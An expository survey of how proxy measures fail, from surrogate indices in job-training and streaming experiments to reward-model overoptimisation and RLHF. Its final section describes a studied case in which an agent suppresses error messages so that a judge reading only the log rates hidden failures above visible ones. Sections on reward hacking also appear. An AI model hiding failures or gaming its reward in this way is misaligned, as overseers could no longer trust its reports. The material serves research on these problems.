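Researchers can test a surrogate index by hiding outcomes that were already measured and using the index to predict them. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN, a Californian job-training programme from the late 1980s. In a randomised trial in Riverside that followed 5,445 welfare recipients for nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

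Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and built the index from 13,725 people in three other places. The table shows their estimates, in percentage points, from different amounts of early data. The simple method assumes the long-term effect will equal the effect so far.

| Quarters of data | Simple method | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
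| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the truth, while the simple method was off by almost a factor of two. But an analyst without the nine-year results would not have known that two quarters were too few and six were enough. The test was also somewhat easy, because the target, average employment over all 36 quarters, included the early quarters used to predict it.

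Athey and colleagues had the hidden data, so they could also check the assumptions. After accounting for six quarters of proxies, they found no sign that the treatment still predicted employment, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, since Riverside residents did about 1 point worse than people elsewhere with the same proxies. This didn't bias the estimate, because a uniform difference cancels out when the treated and control groups are compared. Without assuming surrogacy, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points, and without comparability, from −7.6 to 19.4. Both ranges include negative and positive effects, so even the sign of the answer depended on the assumptions.

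Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise on nine trials in poor and middle-income countries. The treatments ranged from cash grants to deworming, and the trials lasted between 5 and 20 years. On average, the index underestimated the effect by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is more than half of the average true effect of 0.105.

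Bernard and colleagues built each index from the control group of the same trial, so differences between places or decades can hardly explain the shortfall. They suspect the main cause is missing surrogates, meaning that some of the effect passed through things the early surveys did not measure. They also found no evidence that the bias depended on how well the index predicted outcomes in the records used to build it. A close fit to those records is therefore poor evidence that the index will estimate a treatment's effect accurately.

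They suggest that the estimates could be read as a reasonable lower bound. This is safe only if whatever the proxies miss is beneficial, and it would have been disastrous with the heart-rhythm data.

### Streaming, notifications and clickbait

Online companies have much larger collections of tests. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They compared an index built from 14 days of data with the effect measured over 63 days, and the two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time.

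That figure makes the index look better than it is, because about 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not significant, and a rule that always answered "no significant effect" would have agreed that often. (The index found no significant effect in about 86.5 per cent of cases. If both shares are right, agreement could not exceed 92.5 per cent, so one of the three figures must be imprecise.) The results for launch decisions are more useful. Of the variants that would have been launched based on the index, 79 per cent also deserved launching on the 63-day data, and the index identified 65 per cent of all the variants that deserved launching. No variant that the index favoured turned out to be significantly harmful. Here too, the first 14 days were part of the 63-day average.

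Sign reversals do happen elsewhere. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mainly from online platforms. Participants thought that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, but that reversals are more common for changes to content quality or pricing and for aggressive attempts to raise revenue. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and ad-heavy pages for a random group of users, those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When it sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, they spent less time on the site at first but more than the control group a year later.

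The experts also found that the short-run version of the target outcome is often hard to beat as a proxy. But it did badly in Riverside, and in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), decisions optimised for the first one to six months of revenue did no detectably better than the status quo, but an index based on the first month or more gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Which proxy works depends on the kind of change, and the companies learned this by running some tests long enough to see the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires at least a few such tests.

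### A bound with one term that nobody can measure

Can a funder tell in advance whether its link will carry over? In 2010 Shai Ben-David and five co-authors published a bound, in *A theory of learning from different domains*, that separates what the funder can check from what it cannot. It applies to rules that predict success or failure from the proxies. For every rule in a chosen class,

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + D + λ.

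The first term comes from the old records. D measures the distance between the settings. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree in the old setting and how often they disagree in the new one. The funder can estimate D without knowing any outcomes in the new setting, because whether two rules disagree depends only on the readings.

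The last term, λ, is the joint error. Each rule in the class has an error rate in the old setting and another in the new one, and λ is the smallest sum of these two rates for any single rule. To compute it, the funder would need outcomes from the new setting.

The proof compares the funder's rule with the rule that achieves λ, which we can call the joint rule:

1. In the new setting, the funder's rule can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree.
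2. They disagree at most D more often in the new setting than in the old one.
3. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong.

The error in the new setting is therefore at most the joint rule's error there, plus D, plus both rules' errors in the old setting. The joint rule's errors in the two settings add up to λ.

Suppose an indicator was right 90 per cent of the time in the old setting, the states are equally common in both settings, and the readings have the same distribution in both, so D = 0. If the indicator is still right 90 per cent of the time, λ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and the bound is 0.3. If it is now right only 10 per cent of the time, every rule's error rates in the two settings add up to 1, so λ is 1. Following the indicator gives 0.1 + 0.9, reversing it gives 0.9 + 0.1, and always guessing A gives 0.5 + 0.5. The bound is then 1.1, which is useless because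 no error rate can exceed 1. The funder can't use its data to find out which bound applies, because the data are the same in both cases.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, a companion paper by Ben-David and others from the same year, considers three assumptions: the proxy readings have similar distributions in both settings, some rule in the class does well in both, and the link between proxies and outcome is the same in both at every value of the proxies. It proves that if either of the first two is missing, the other two cannot guarantee success for any learner that sees no outcomes from the new setting.

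Even if a proxy has the same link to the outcome in both settings, the old records may not show what that link is. Suppose the old participants scored between 0 and 50 on a test, and those above 20 succeeded. The new participants score between 50 and 100. The old records perfectly fit both a rule that everyone above 20 succeeds and a rule that only people between 20 and 60 do. Whichever rule is true applies to both groups, but the old records can't show whether new participants who score above 60 will succeed.

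Similar distributions don't help the learner if no rule in its class works in both settings. Suppose every old case has an odd score between 1 and 1,000 and fails, while every new case has an even score in that range and succeeds. If the class contains only rules with a single cut-off, those rules can barely distinguish the two settings, and D is about 0.002. Yet the rule "everyone fails" is always right in the old setting and always wrong in the new one. The example is artificial, but it shows that D measures only the differences that rules in the class can detect.

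### A robot that waters cacti

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests the same kind of inference on a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only in the left half of the room. A neural network learns to predict rewards from what the robot sees there, and the robot uses the predictions everywhere.

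With ordinary plants on both sides, the robot did about as well on the right as on the left. The problem is formally unsolvable, because nothing the robot observes rules out a world where watering on the right is bad. The network still succeeded because plants on the right look like plants on the left and the same rewards apply.

The researchers then put four cacti on the right, where watering one reduces the reward by 1. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. It had never seen the penalty, and although the cacti looked different, the network responded to them as it did to ordinary plants. An analyst could have foreseen the problem, because no cactus appears in the monitored half. This violates the overlap part of comparability, and an analyst can detect the violation without outcome data. An analyst would get no such warning about the short-lived jobs in the funder's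 example, because a job at six months looks the same in both data sets.

In a last experiment, the robot saw rewards for both plants and cacti on the left and met new kinds of plant on the right. It watered one of them about four times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants on the left. The new plant's code, [1, 0, 0], was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus, [0, 1, 1], and the researchers suspect that the network took it for a kind of super-plant. (The average varied a great deal between runs, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.8 to 8.)

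To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The method repeatedly draws ten of these models and improves the robot's behaviour using the one or five under which that behaviour scores lowest. This cut watering of that new plant to about a fifth, while the robot watered ordinary plants slightly more often. The method works when the models' predictions differ on unfamiliar cases, so it offers little protection against an error they all share.

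### More proxies, wider margins or closer cases

A funder can try to make surrogacy more plausible by measuring more of the steps between the programme and the outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advert judged by clicks. Clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product, but measuring time spent on the seller's website would help to reveal this. In the job example, the funder could also measure wages, type of contract and whether people still have the same job after a year. The most valuable additions are measures that could reveal a harmful side effect. A measure that only improves the fit to old records may not reduce the bias.

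The funder can also work out how wrong the link would have to be to change its decision. Suppose the two ten-year success rates from the survey, 60 and 20 per cent, could each be off by up to c, so the difference between them could be off by up to 2c. Since the programme raises employment at six months by 0.2, the estimated gain of 0.08 could be off by up to 0.4c, and it stays positive as long as c is below 20 percentage points. A smaller direct effect of the programme could cancel the gain. By Athey and colleagues' formula, a direct effect of up to c can shift the estimate by up to about 0.96c, so 8 or 9 points would be enough. The funder therefore has more reason to worry that the programme leads to worse jobs than that the survey is out of date.

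*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) builds such a margin into the surrogate itself by checking that the surrogate stays positively aligned with the treatment's effect on the outcome across a specified range of shifts. The analyst still has to choose that range using information other than the proxies.

The remaining option is to look for past cases that resemble the new one as closely as possible. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes one decision about a new proxy at Netflix, which used 123 past tests that its researchers had chosen for their similarity to the tests they expected to run. Sigerson and colleagues' participants likewise thought that a surrogate works well only within a class of experiments. An index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes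 to ranking. Even if the new case looks the same as the old ones, a proxy can stop tracking the outcome because people have started trying to influence the proxy.

The link between short-run and long-run effects can look stronger than it is in past experiments when both are measured on the same users. If a test's treatment group happens to contain users who are more active, its 7-day and 60-day figures will both be high. Across many tests, such chance differences make the estimated short-run and long-run effects strongly correlated even if no treatment had a real effect. One remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves and compare the short-run effect in one half with the long-run effect in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are independent, so only real effects make the estimates correlated.

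A funder with records from several places can also leave out one place at a time, predict its outcomes from the others and measure the errors. These errors are a fair guide to the new case only if it resembles those places. But cases with known outcomes are a selected group. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually stop obviously bad experiments early, so their long-run records contain few examples of serious harm, and a surrogate may pass every test without ever being tried on a harmful treatment.

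## What strong optimisation does to a proxy

A funder that has checked its proxy on many past cases knows how wrong it is on average. But the funder backs the application with the highest score rather than an average one, and a score can be high because the application is good or because the proxy greatly overrates it. Picking the highest score therefore also selects for large errors, even when nobody is trying to cheat.

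### The best of a thousand applications

Suppose the funder scores 1,000 applications. Each score is the application's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score averages about 4.6. Because true value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of any score on average, so the winning application is worth about 2.3. A funder that could see true values would find one worth about 3.2.

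The proxy is still useful here, because an application picked at random is worth 0 on average. A wider search also keeps helping. This changes if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Its standard deviation is 0.87, so by that measure the proxy is slightly more accurate than before.

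| Applications searched | Top score, normal error | True value of the winner, normal error | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

Among a million applications, the largest heavy-tailed error is around 100, while the largest true value is about 5. The funder can then learn almost nothing from the top score except which application had the largest error. The funder does worse with a hundred applications than with ten, even though the top score keeps rising, which is called *overoptimisation*.

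### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment.

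The curse weakens as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler traced the wrong figures to a simulation error. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent.

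The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the curse inflates the estimate but doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If the errors are normally distributed, the funder still makes the best choice its scores allow, but it expects twice what it will get.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to move each estimate toward the average before comparing them. In the first example, this means halving every score, which corrects the forecast without changing the choice. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1. One application scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, and another scores 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each score by 1 plus its error variance gives 0.6 and 1.2, so the funder should back the second application, although its original score was lower.

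To make this correction, the funder has to know how much of the variation in scores comes from true values. If scores have a variance of 2, true values could contribute 1 and error 1, or true values 0.2 and error 1.8. The funder should halve the scores in the first case and divide them by ten in the second. Scoring each application again would not fully settle this, because some errors would recur.

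The same trouble affects studies that use a model to choose decisions and then to estimate how much those decisions help. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked for such studies in ten years of the journal *Management Science*. Of the 55 they identified, 53 used a model to estimate the results of decisions that nobody had taken. In 35 of these, the same model had also chosen the decisions.

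Bastani and colleagues then simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to help them find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent, within the 22 to 75 per cent range in published studies of real refugees.

They show that this can happen even with an accurate, stable and well-calibrated model. It can also happen when one model is used to choose the assignments and another, fitted on separate data, to evaluate them, because both models may make the same simplifications and so overestimate the value of the same placements.

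If the original assignments were random, analysts can get a better estimate by looking at how many refugees found work among those who happened to be sent to the city the algorithm would have chosen. This estimate is unbiased, but with ten equally likely cities it uses only about a tenth of the data, so it is noisy. One of the teams whose results Bastani and colleagues question has started producing such estimates, and the preliminary results look promising. A funder that never observes success can't use this method, because it requires data on the outcome.

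### High scores close to home

Chatbot developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a *reward model* to predict their preferences. They train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To limit the damage from errors in the scores, they usually penalise distance from the original chatbot, measured by *KL divergence*. KL divergence is the average, over the trained chatbot's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one.

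*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail. If the original policy's scores have a heavy tail, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

For example, with the 1/x³ error, the original policy produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A new policy that produces such errors once in a hundred outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 once in ten thousand outputs, it gains the same 15 at a divergence of 0.0024. The policy's true value hardly changes, because nearly all its outputs are unchanged. With normally distributed scores, a gain of 15 standard deviations would need a divergence of at least 112.5.

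Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Independence matters here. They give an example in which the true value is standard normal and the proxy is exact whenever that value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside the range, the proxy adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is right on average at every true value. But a score above 5 comes from a mediocre option more than 10,000 times as often as from an excellent one. However high the funder sets the bar, the expected true value levels off. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It works out at 1, because mediocre options near 1 need the smallest error to clear the bar. Either way, searching harder stops paying.)

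Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails are in practice by sampling outputs from open models, and found that the reward scores looked roughly normal in most of their tests. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of outputs would raise the average score by about 0.03 at a divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, though a stronger search might find worse ones. But if errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value, overoptimisation shouldn't occur, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in real reward models depend on the true value.

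### What theorems say about imperfect proxies

A proxy can also go wrong when its error isn't random. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a case where several features of the world add to a person's utility and compete for limited resources, but the proxy rewards only some of them.

Suppose a clinic divides ten staff hours between speed and care. Its true value is the square root of the hours spent on speed plus the square root of the hours spent on care, but the proxy includes only the first term. Going from two hours on speed to five raises the proxy from 1.4 to 2.2 and the true value from 4.2 to 4.5. Beyond five hours, the proxy keeps rising but the true value falls. When all ten hours go to speed, both equal 3.2, and the true value is lower than it was at two hours.

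Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave conditions under which optimising any such incomplete proxy eventually makes the true utility arbitrarily low. The neglected features must be able to keep getting worse, which isn't so in the clinic, where care cannot fall below zero hours. They also showed that people can do better by revising the proxy as the world changes, but somebody has to notice that care is declining to do that.

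In 2022, Joar Skalse and co-authors called a proxy *unhackable* if a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. They proved that if the learner can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases where one of the two rewards is constant.

Unhackability is a demanding condition, and a proxy can fail it even when it ranks every option correctly. Suppose three programmes are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and their proxy scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. A funder that backs the best programme with probability 0.52 and the worst otherwise gets an expected proxy score of 0.52, which is higher than the middle programme's 0.5. But the expected true value of that choice is also 0.52, which is lower than the middle programme's 0.6. If the funder could only pick one programme outright,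 the same proxy would be unhackable.

In 2024 Jacek Karwowski and co-authors used geometry to explain when this conflict appears during training. They described a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in a fixed direction. If the angle θ between these directions is below 90 degrees, the true reward also rises as long as the learner moves straight along the proxy's direction.

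The set of possible policies has flat faces, however, and a learner that reaches one has to move along it. If its path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, and θ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the path may make an angle as large as φ + θ with the true reward's direction. The true reward is certain to rise only while that sum is below 90 degrees. So if θ is at most 30 degrees, stopping when φ reaches 60 degrees prevents overoptimisation. This rule may stop the learner while the true reward could still rise, and it needs an upper limit on θ that the learner can't get from the proxy.

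Lukas Fluri and co-authors studied whether a low error on the training data protects the learner. Suppose one in 10,000 answers in a chatbot's data gives dangerous instructions and is truly worth −1. The reward model gives these answers a score of 1 and every other answer its true value, which is never above 0.9. Its average error is 0.0002, but a chatbot that maximises the score will give only dangerous instructions.

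They proved that a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. How small it must be depends on how well the data covers each kind of answer. If every kind makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of ε means the error on any one kind is at most ε/p, so by the earlier 2b bound the regret is at most 2ε/p. With p = 0.0001, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 this way requires an average error below 0.000005. For any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret, and penalising distance from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem in general.

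Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors (2025) assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward under a trusted reference policy. Call the correlation r and measure all gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

Here χ² is a policy's distance from the reference policy, measured as the average squared relative change in the probability of each outcome. The result follows because the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward, and no policy at distance χ² can raise the average of the remainder by more than √χ².

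Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. A policy that keeps the top-scoring tenth of outcomes has χ² = 9 and gains 1.75 on the proxy, so its true gain is at least 0.5. A policy that keeps the top hundredth gains 2.67 on the proxy, but χ² is 99 and the formula subtracts 4.34, so it no longer guarantees any true gain. The true gain might still be large, and would be 2.4 if the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal. But we can't infer much about the top hundredth from a correlation of 0.9 across ordinary outcomes.

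Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest possible proxy score. They ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed proxy must contain for such an agent to avoid catastrophe. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold chosen between the modest but harmless performance of an uninformed policy and the near-zero performance that results from optimising a meaningless reward.

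Marklund and colleagues' lower bound, in bits, is D/a. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with a probability equal to the threshold and the other with a probability close to the value of optimising a meaningless reward. The denominator, a, is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. If the threshold is 0.5, the other coin's probability is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. They argue that the real figure is far higher, because specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes and most specified outcomes would be out of reach.

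Their warning therefore depends on those estimates as well as on the theorem. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. They argue that this barely lowers the requirement in their example of a coding agent.

### When a wrong score helps

In these results, every error is a possible source of harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error's effect depends on the learner's starting policy and on how it learns. The paper studies *policy gradient*, the usual method for training language models with rewards. In its simplest model, the policy shifts toward an output at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward.

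Suppose an excellent output is worth 1 and has probability 0.01, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has probability 0.2, and all others are worth −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the probability of the excellent output grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and that of the mediocre one at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre output soon has most of the probability, and progress stalls. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the average proxy reward is −0.98, and only the excellent output scores above average. Shang and colleagues proved that such an error can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time if the excellent output is rare enough at the start.

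The same error would harm a learner that draws ten outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With correct scores, the output it keeps is worth 0.65 on average. If the mediocre output is scored at −1, the learner chooses at random whenever the ten don't include the excellent output, and the average drops to −0.48.

Other errors hardly affect policy gradient training. An output that the initial policy almost never produces has little influence on training for a long time, whatever its score. An output that scores below the average usually becomes less likely anyway, so how far below it scores makes little difference. Shang and colleagues' proofs assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a much simpler model than a neural network, but they found similar patterns when they trained language models.

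### Experiments that can see the truth

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced the standard experiment on overoptimisation in 2022. They used a fixed reward model, the *gold* model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines in methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model.

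Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Their theory treats each answer's true value as an independent normal variable. For a KL divergence of K and M comparisons, the gain cannot exceed either of these limits, in standard deviations:

√(2K) and √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that limit from 3.8 to 5.2. Five hundred times as much data therefore buys about 37 per cent more. The formulas also suggest letting K grow with the logarithm of pM, because a larger budget brings a risk of overoptimisation and no further gain.

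Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 candidate answers each. For each proxy, they picked the answer with the highest proxy score from samples of different sizes, then recorded the highest gold score across all sizes.

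With the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80 per cent for a square root of M and 57 per cent for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the two logarithmic curves fit almost equally well for that proxy. With the larger proxies, tests favoured the predicted curve. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the preference labels.

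Shang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how useful it is. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the truth. They measured accuracy in the usual way, as how often a reward model ranks the better answer first, and also with versions that ignore mistakes that are harmless according to their theory. These versions usually predicted the true gain better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. A developer who picks the most accurate reward model may therefore end up with a worse chatbot.

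Automatic checks are imperfect too. Software tests, for example, can miss bugs. Suppose a model solves a task in 10 per cent of its attempts, and the tests pass every correct solution and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Of the solutions that pass, 0.10/(0.10 + 0.045), or 69 per cent, are correct. More attempts make it more likely that at least one solution passes, but they leave this share unchanged. On a harder task, with a success rate of 1 per cent, only 17 per cent of passing solutions are correct. Training on the test results can lower this share further if the model learns to produce mistakes that pass.

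Even when a check makes no mistakes, designers still have to decide whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once. An instruction might be, for example, to start the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit succeeded.

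All of these researchers could see when the true score peaked because their truth was a model or rule that could score every answer. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to choose the best sample size for each proxy. A developer whose target is whether advice helped people has no such scores. In the clinic example, someone who saw only the proxy would see it rise from 1.4 to 3.2, with no sign of the turning point at 2.2. Experiments with a gold model also miss that model's own mistakes, because they treat its scores as correct.

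### What the remedies secure

Staying near a trusted policy limits how much a learner can lose, even when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If the true outcome lies between 0 and 1, a policy at a KL divergence of K from the trusted policy can be worse by at most √(K/2), which is 0.1 when K = 0.02. This guarantee doesn't require observing the outcome. But the same formula also caps the possible gain, and the limit on losses soon becomes too loose to be useful as K grows. Choosing the best of ten outputs gives K = 1.4, which allows a loss of up to 0.84.

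The learner must know how the gain compares with the risk to choose K well, and that depends on the true outcome. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a proxy can carry arbitrarily little information and still beat the best uninformed policy when optimised by the right amount. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that the right amount exists but not how to find it. Aouad and colleagues give a formula for how K should grow with the data, but a developer still needs true scores to find the starting point.

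Laidlaw and co-authors recommend penalising χ² divergence instead, measured over the situations a policy leads to as well as its individual actions. Their bound then gives a guaranteed minimum for the true gain, as long as someone has estimated r, the correlation between the proxy and the true outcome, on cases where both were observed.

A developer can also cap the reward, which removes heavy tails from the score. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error. Capped rewards, for example, would give a trading program no incentive to prefer a large loss to an enormous one.

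*Pessimism* means subtracting a margin for error from each score before choosing. Suppose A scores 0.9 with a margin of 0.5 and B scores 0.7 with a margin of 0.1. A pessimist picks B, because its adjusted score is 0.6 and A's is 0.4. If every margin is valid, the chosen option is worse than the best one by at most twice the best option's margin. Without pessimism, the largest error in any score could decide the choice. Pessimism therefore helps when the best option is well understood, but it offers little when that option is unfamiliar. The margins also have to come from data on the true outcome or from assumptions about it.

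*Ensembles* combine several proxies by averaging them or taking the lowest score. Suppose the funder averages three scores for each of its 1,000 applications. If the errors are normal and independent, the winner's true value rises from 2.3 to 2.8. If the three scores share half of their error variance, it rises only to 2.5, and averaging more such scores would not raise it above 2.65. Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

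Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. Karwowski and co-authors' rule needs an upper limit on θ, and most experiments use the gold score to choose the stopping point. A developer who can audit the true outcome in some cases could compare versions of the model saved at different stages. If true scores have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.2 between two versions takes about 200 audits of each, enough to make the difference twice its standard error. The version with the best audit results will probably look better than it is, because the optimizer's curse applies to audits too. The developer therefore needs a fresh set of audits to estimate how good that version is.

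## Learning from judges who see only part of the outcome

When a judge rates a chatbot's answer or an agent's work, the proxy is the judge's opinion. Ratings can be wrong because the judge saw only part of what happened. A learner that can influence what the judge sees may raise its ratings without doing better work.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for training on people's comparisons, usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In the paper's model, the learner sees everything and the judge sees only a report, such as a log file.

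### What the judge believes happened

A *history* is everything that happens in one run. Each history has a *return*, which is its true value to the judge. Several histories can produce the same report, so a judge who reads a report gives each possible history a probability. The *belief matrix* lists these probabilities, with one row per report and one column per history. The judge values each report at the probability-weighted average of the histories' returns.

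When judges compare two reports whose values differ by d, they prefer the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), or 73 per cent of the time if d is 1. With enough comparisons, the learner can reverse this formula and recover every difference in value. Standard RLHF assumes that the judge saw the whole history, so it treats the value of the report as the return of the history. Lang and colleagues show that, if each history always produces the same report, such a learner maximises the average value of its reports, which is the average return that the judge believes it achieved.

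### Hiding a failure

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Installing the driver adds 1 to the agent's reward. CUDA adds 10 if the installation works, which happens half the time in this version, and a failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The judge dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

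If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or hidden a failure, which is worth −5. A judge who thinks these equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the judge rates the agent higher when it hides the failure.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True average return | Average value to the judge |
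|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last policy. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation* because the judge rates the chosen policy above the best one and overestimates its returns by more on average, here by 1.5. The term doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

A more suspicious judge would prevent the problem in this case. Once the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, a silent log looks worse to it than a visible failure, so the agent logs its errors. In simulation, trained agents switched to logging errors at the calculated threshold.

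### Paying to be seen

Suspicion can also do harm. In a second example, the agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installation again works half the time. A success is worth 5 and a failure is worth −1. A failure always appears in the log, but by default a success leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. A verbose setting records successes, but it also clutters the log, and the clutter is worth −1 to the judge.

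The last two columns show how the choices look to a judge who thinks a silent log means success 10 per cent of the time, and to one who thinks it means success 90 per cent of the time. All figures leave out the value of Python.

| The agent | True average return | Judge with 10% trust | Judge with 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't try | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| installs NumPy, default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
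| installs NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the suspicious judge, the agent chooses the verbose log and gives up 0.5 of true return to prove that it did the work. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy reduces how much the judge underestimates returns but has a lower true return. With the trusting judge, the agent doesn't try, because it earns 4.5 with a silent log and avoids the risk of a visible failure.

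The default log doesn't win at any level of trust, because it produces the silent log in half the runs and a visible failure in the rest, while doing nothing produces the silent log every time.

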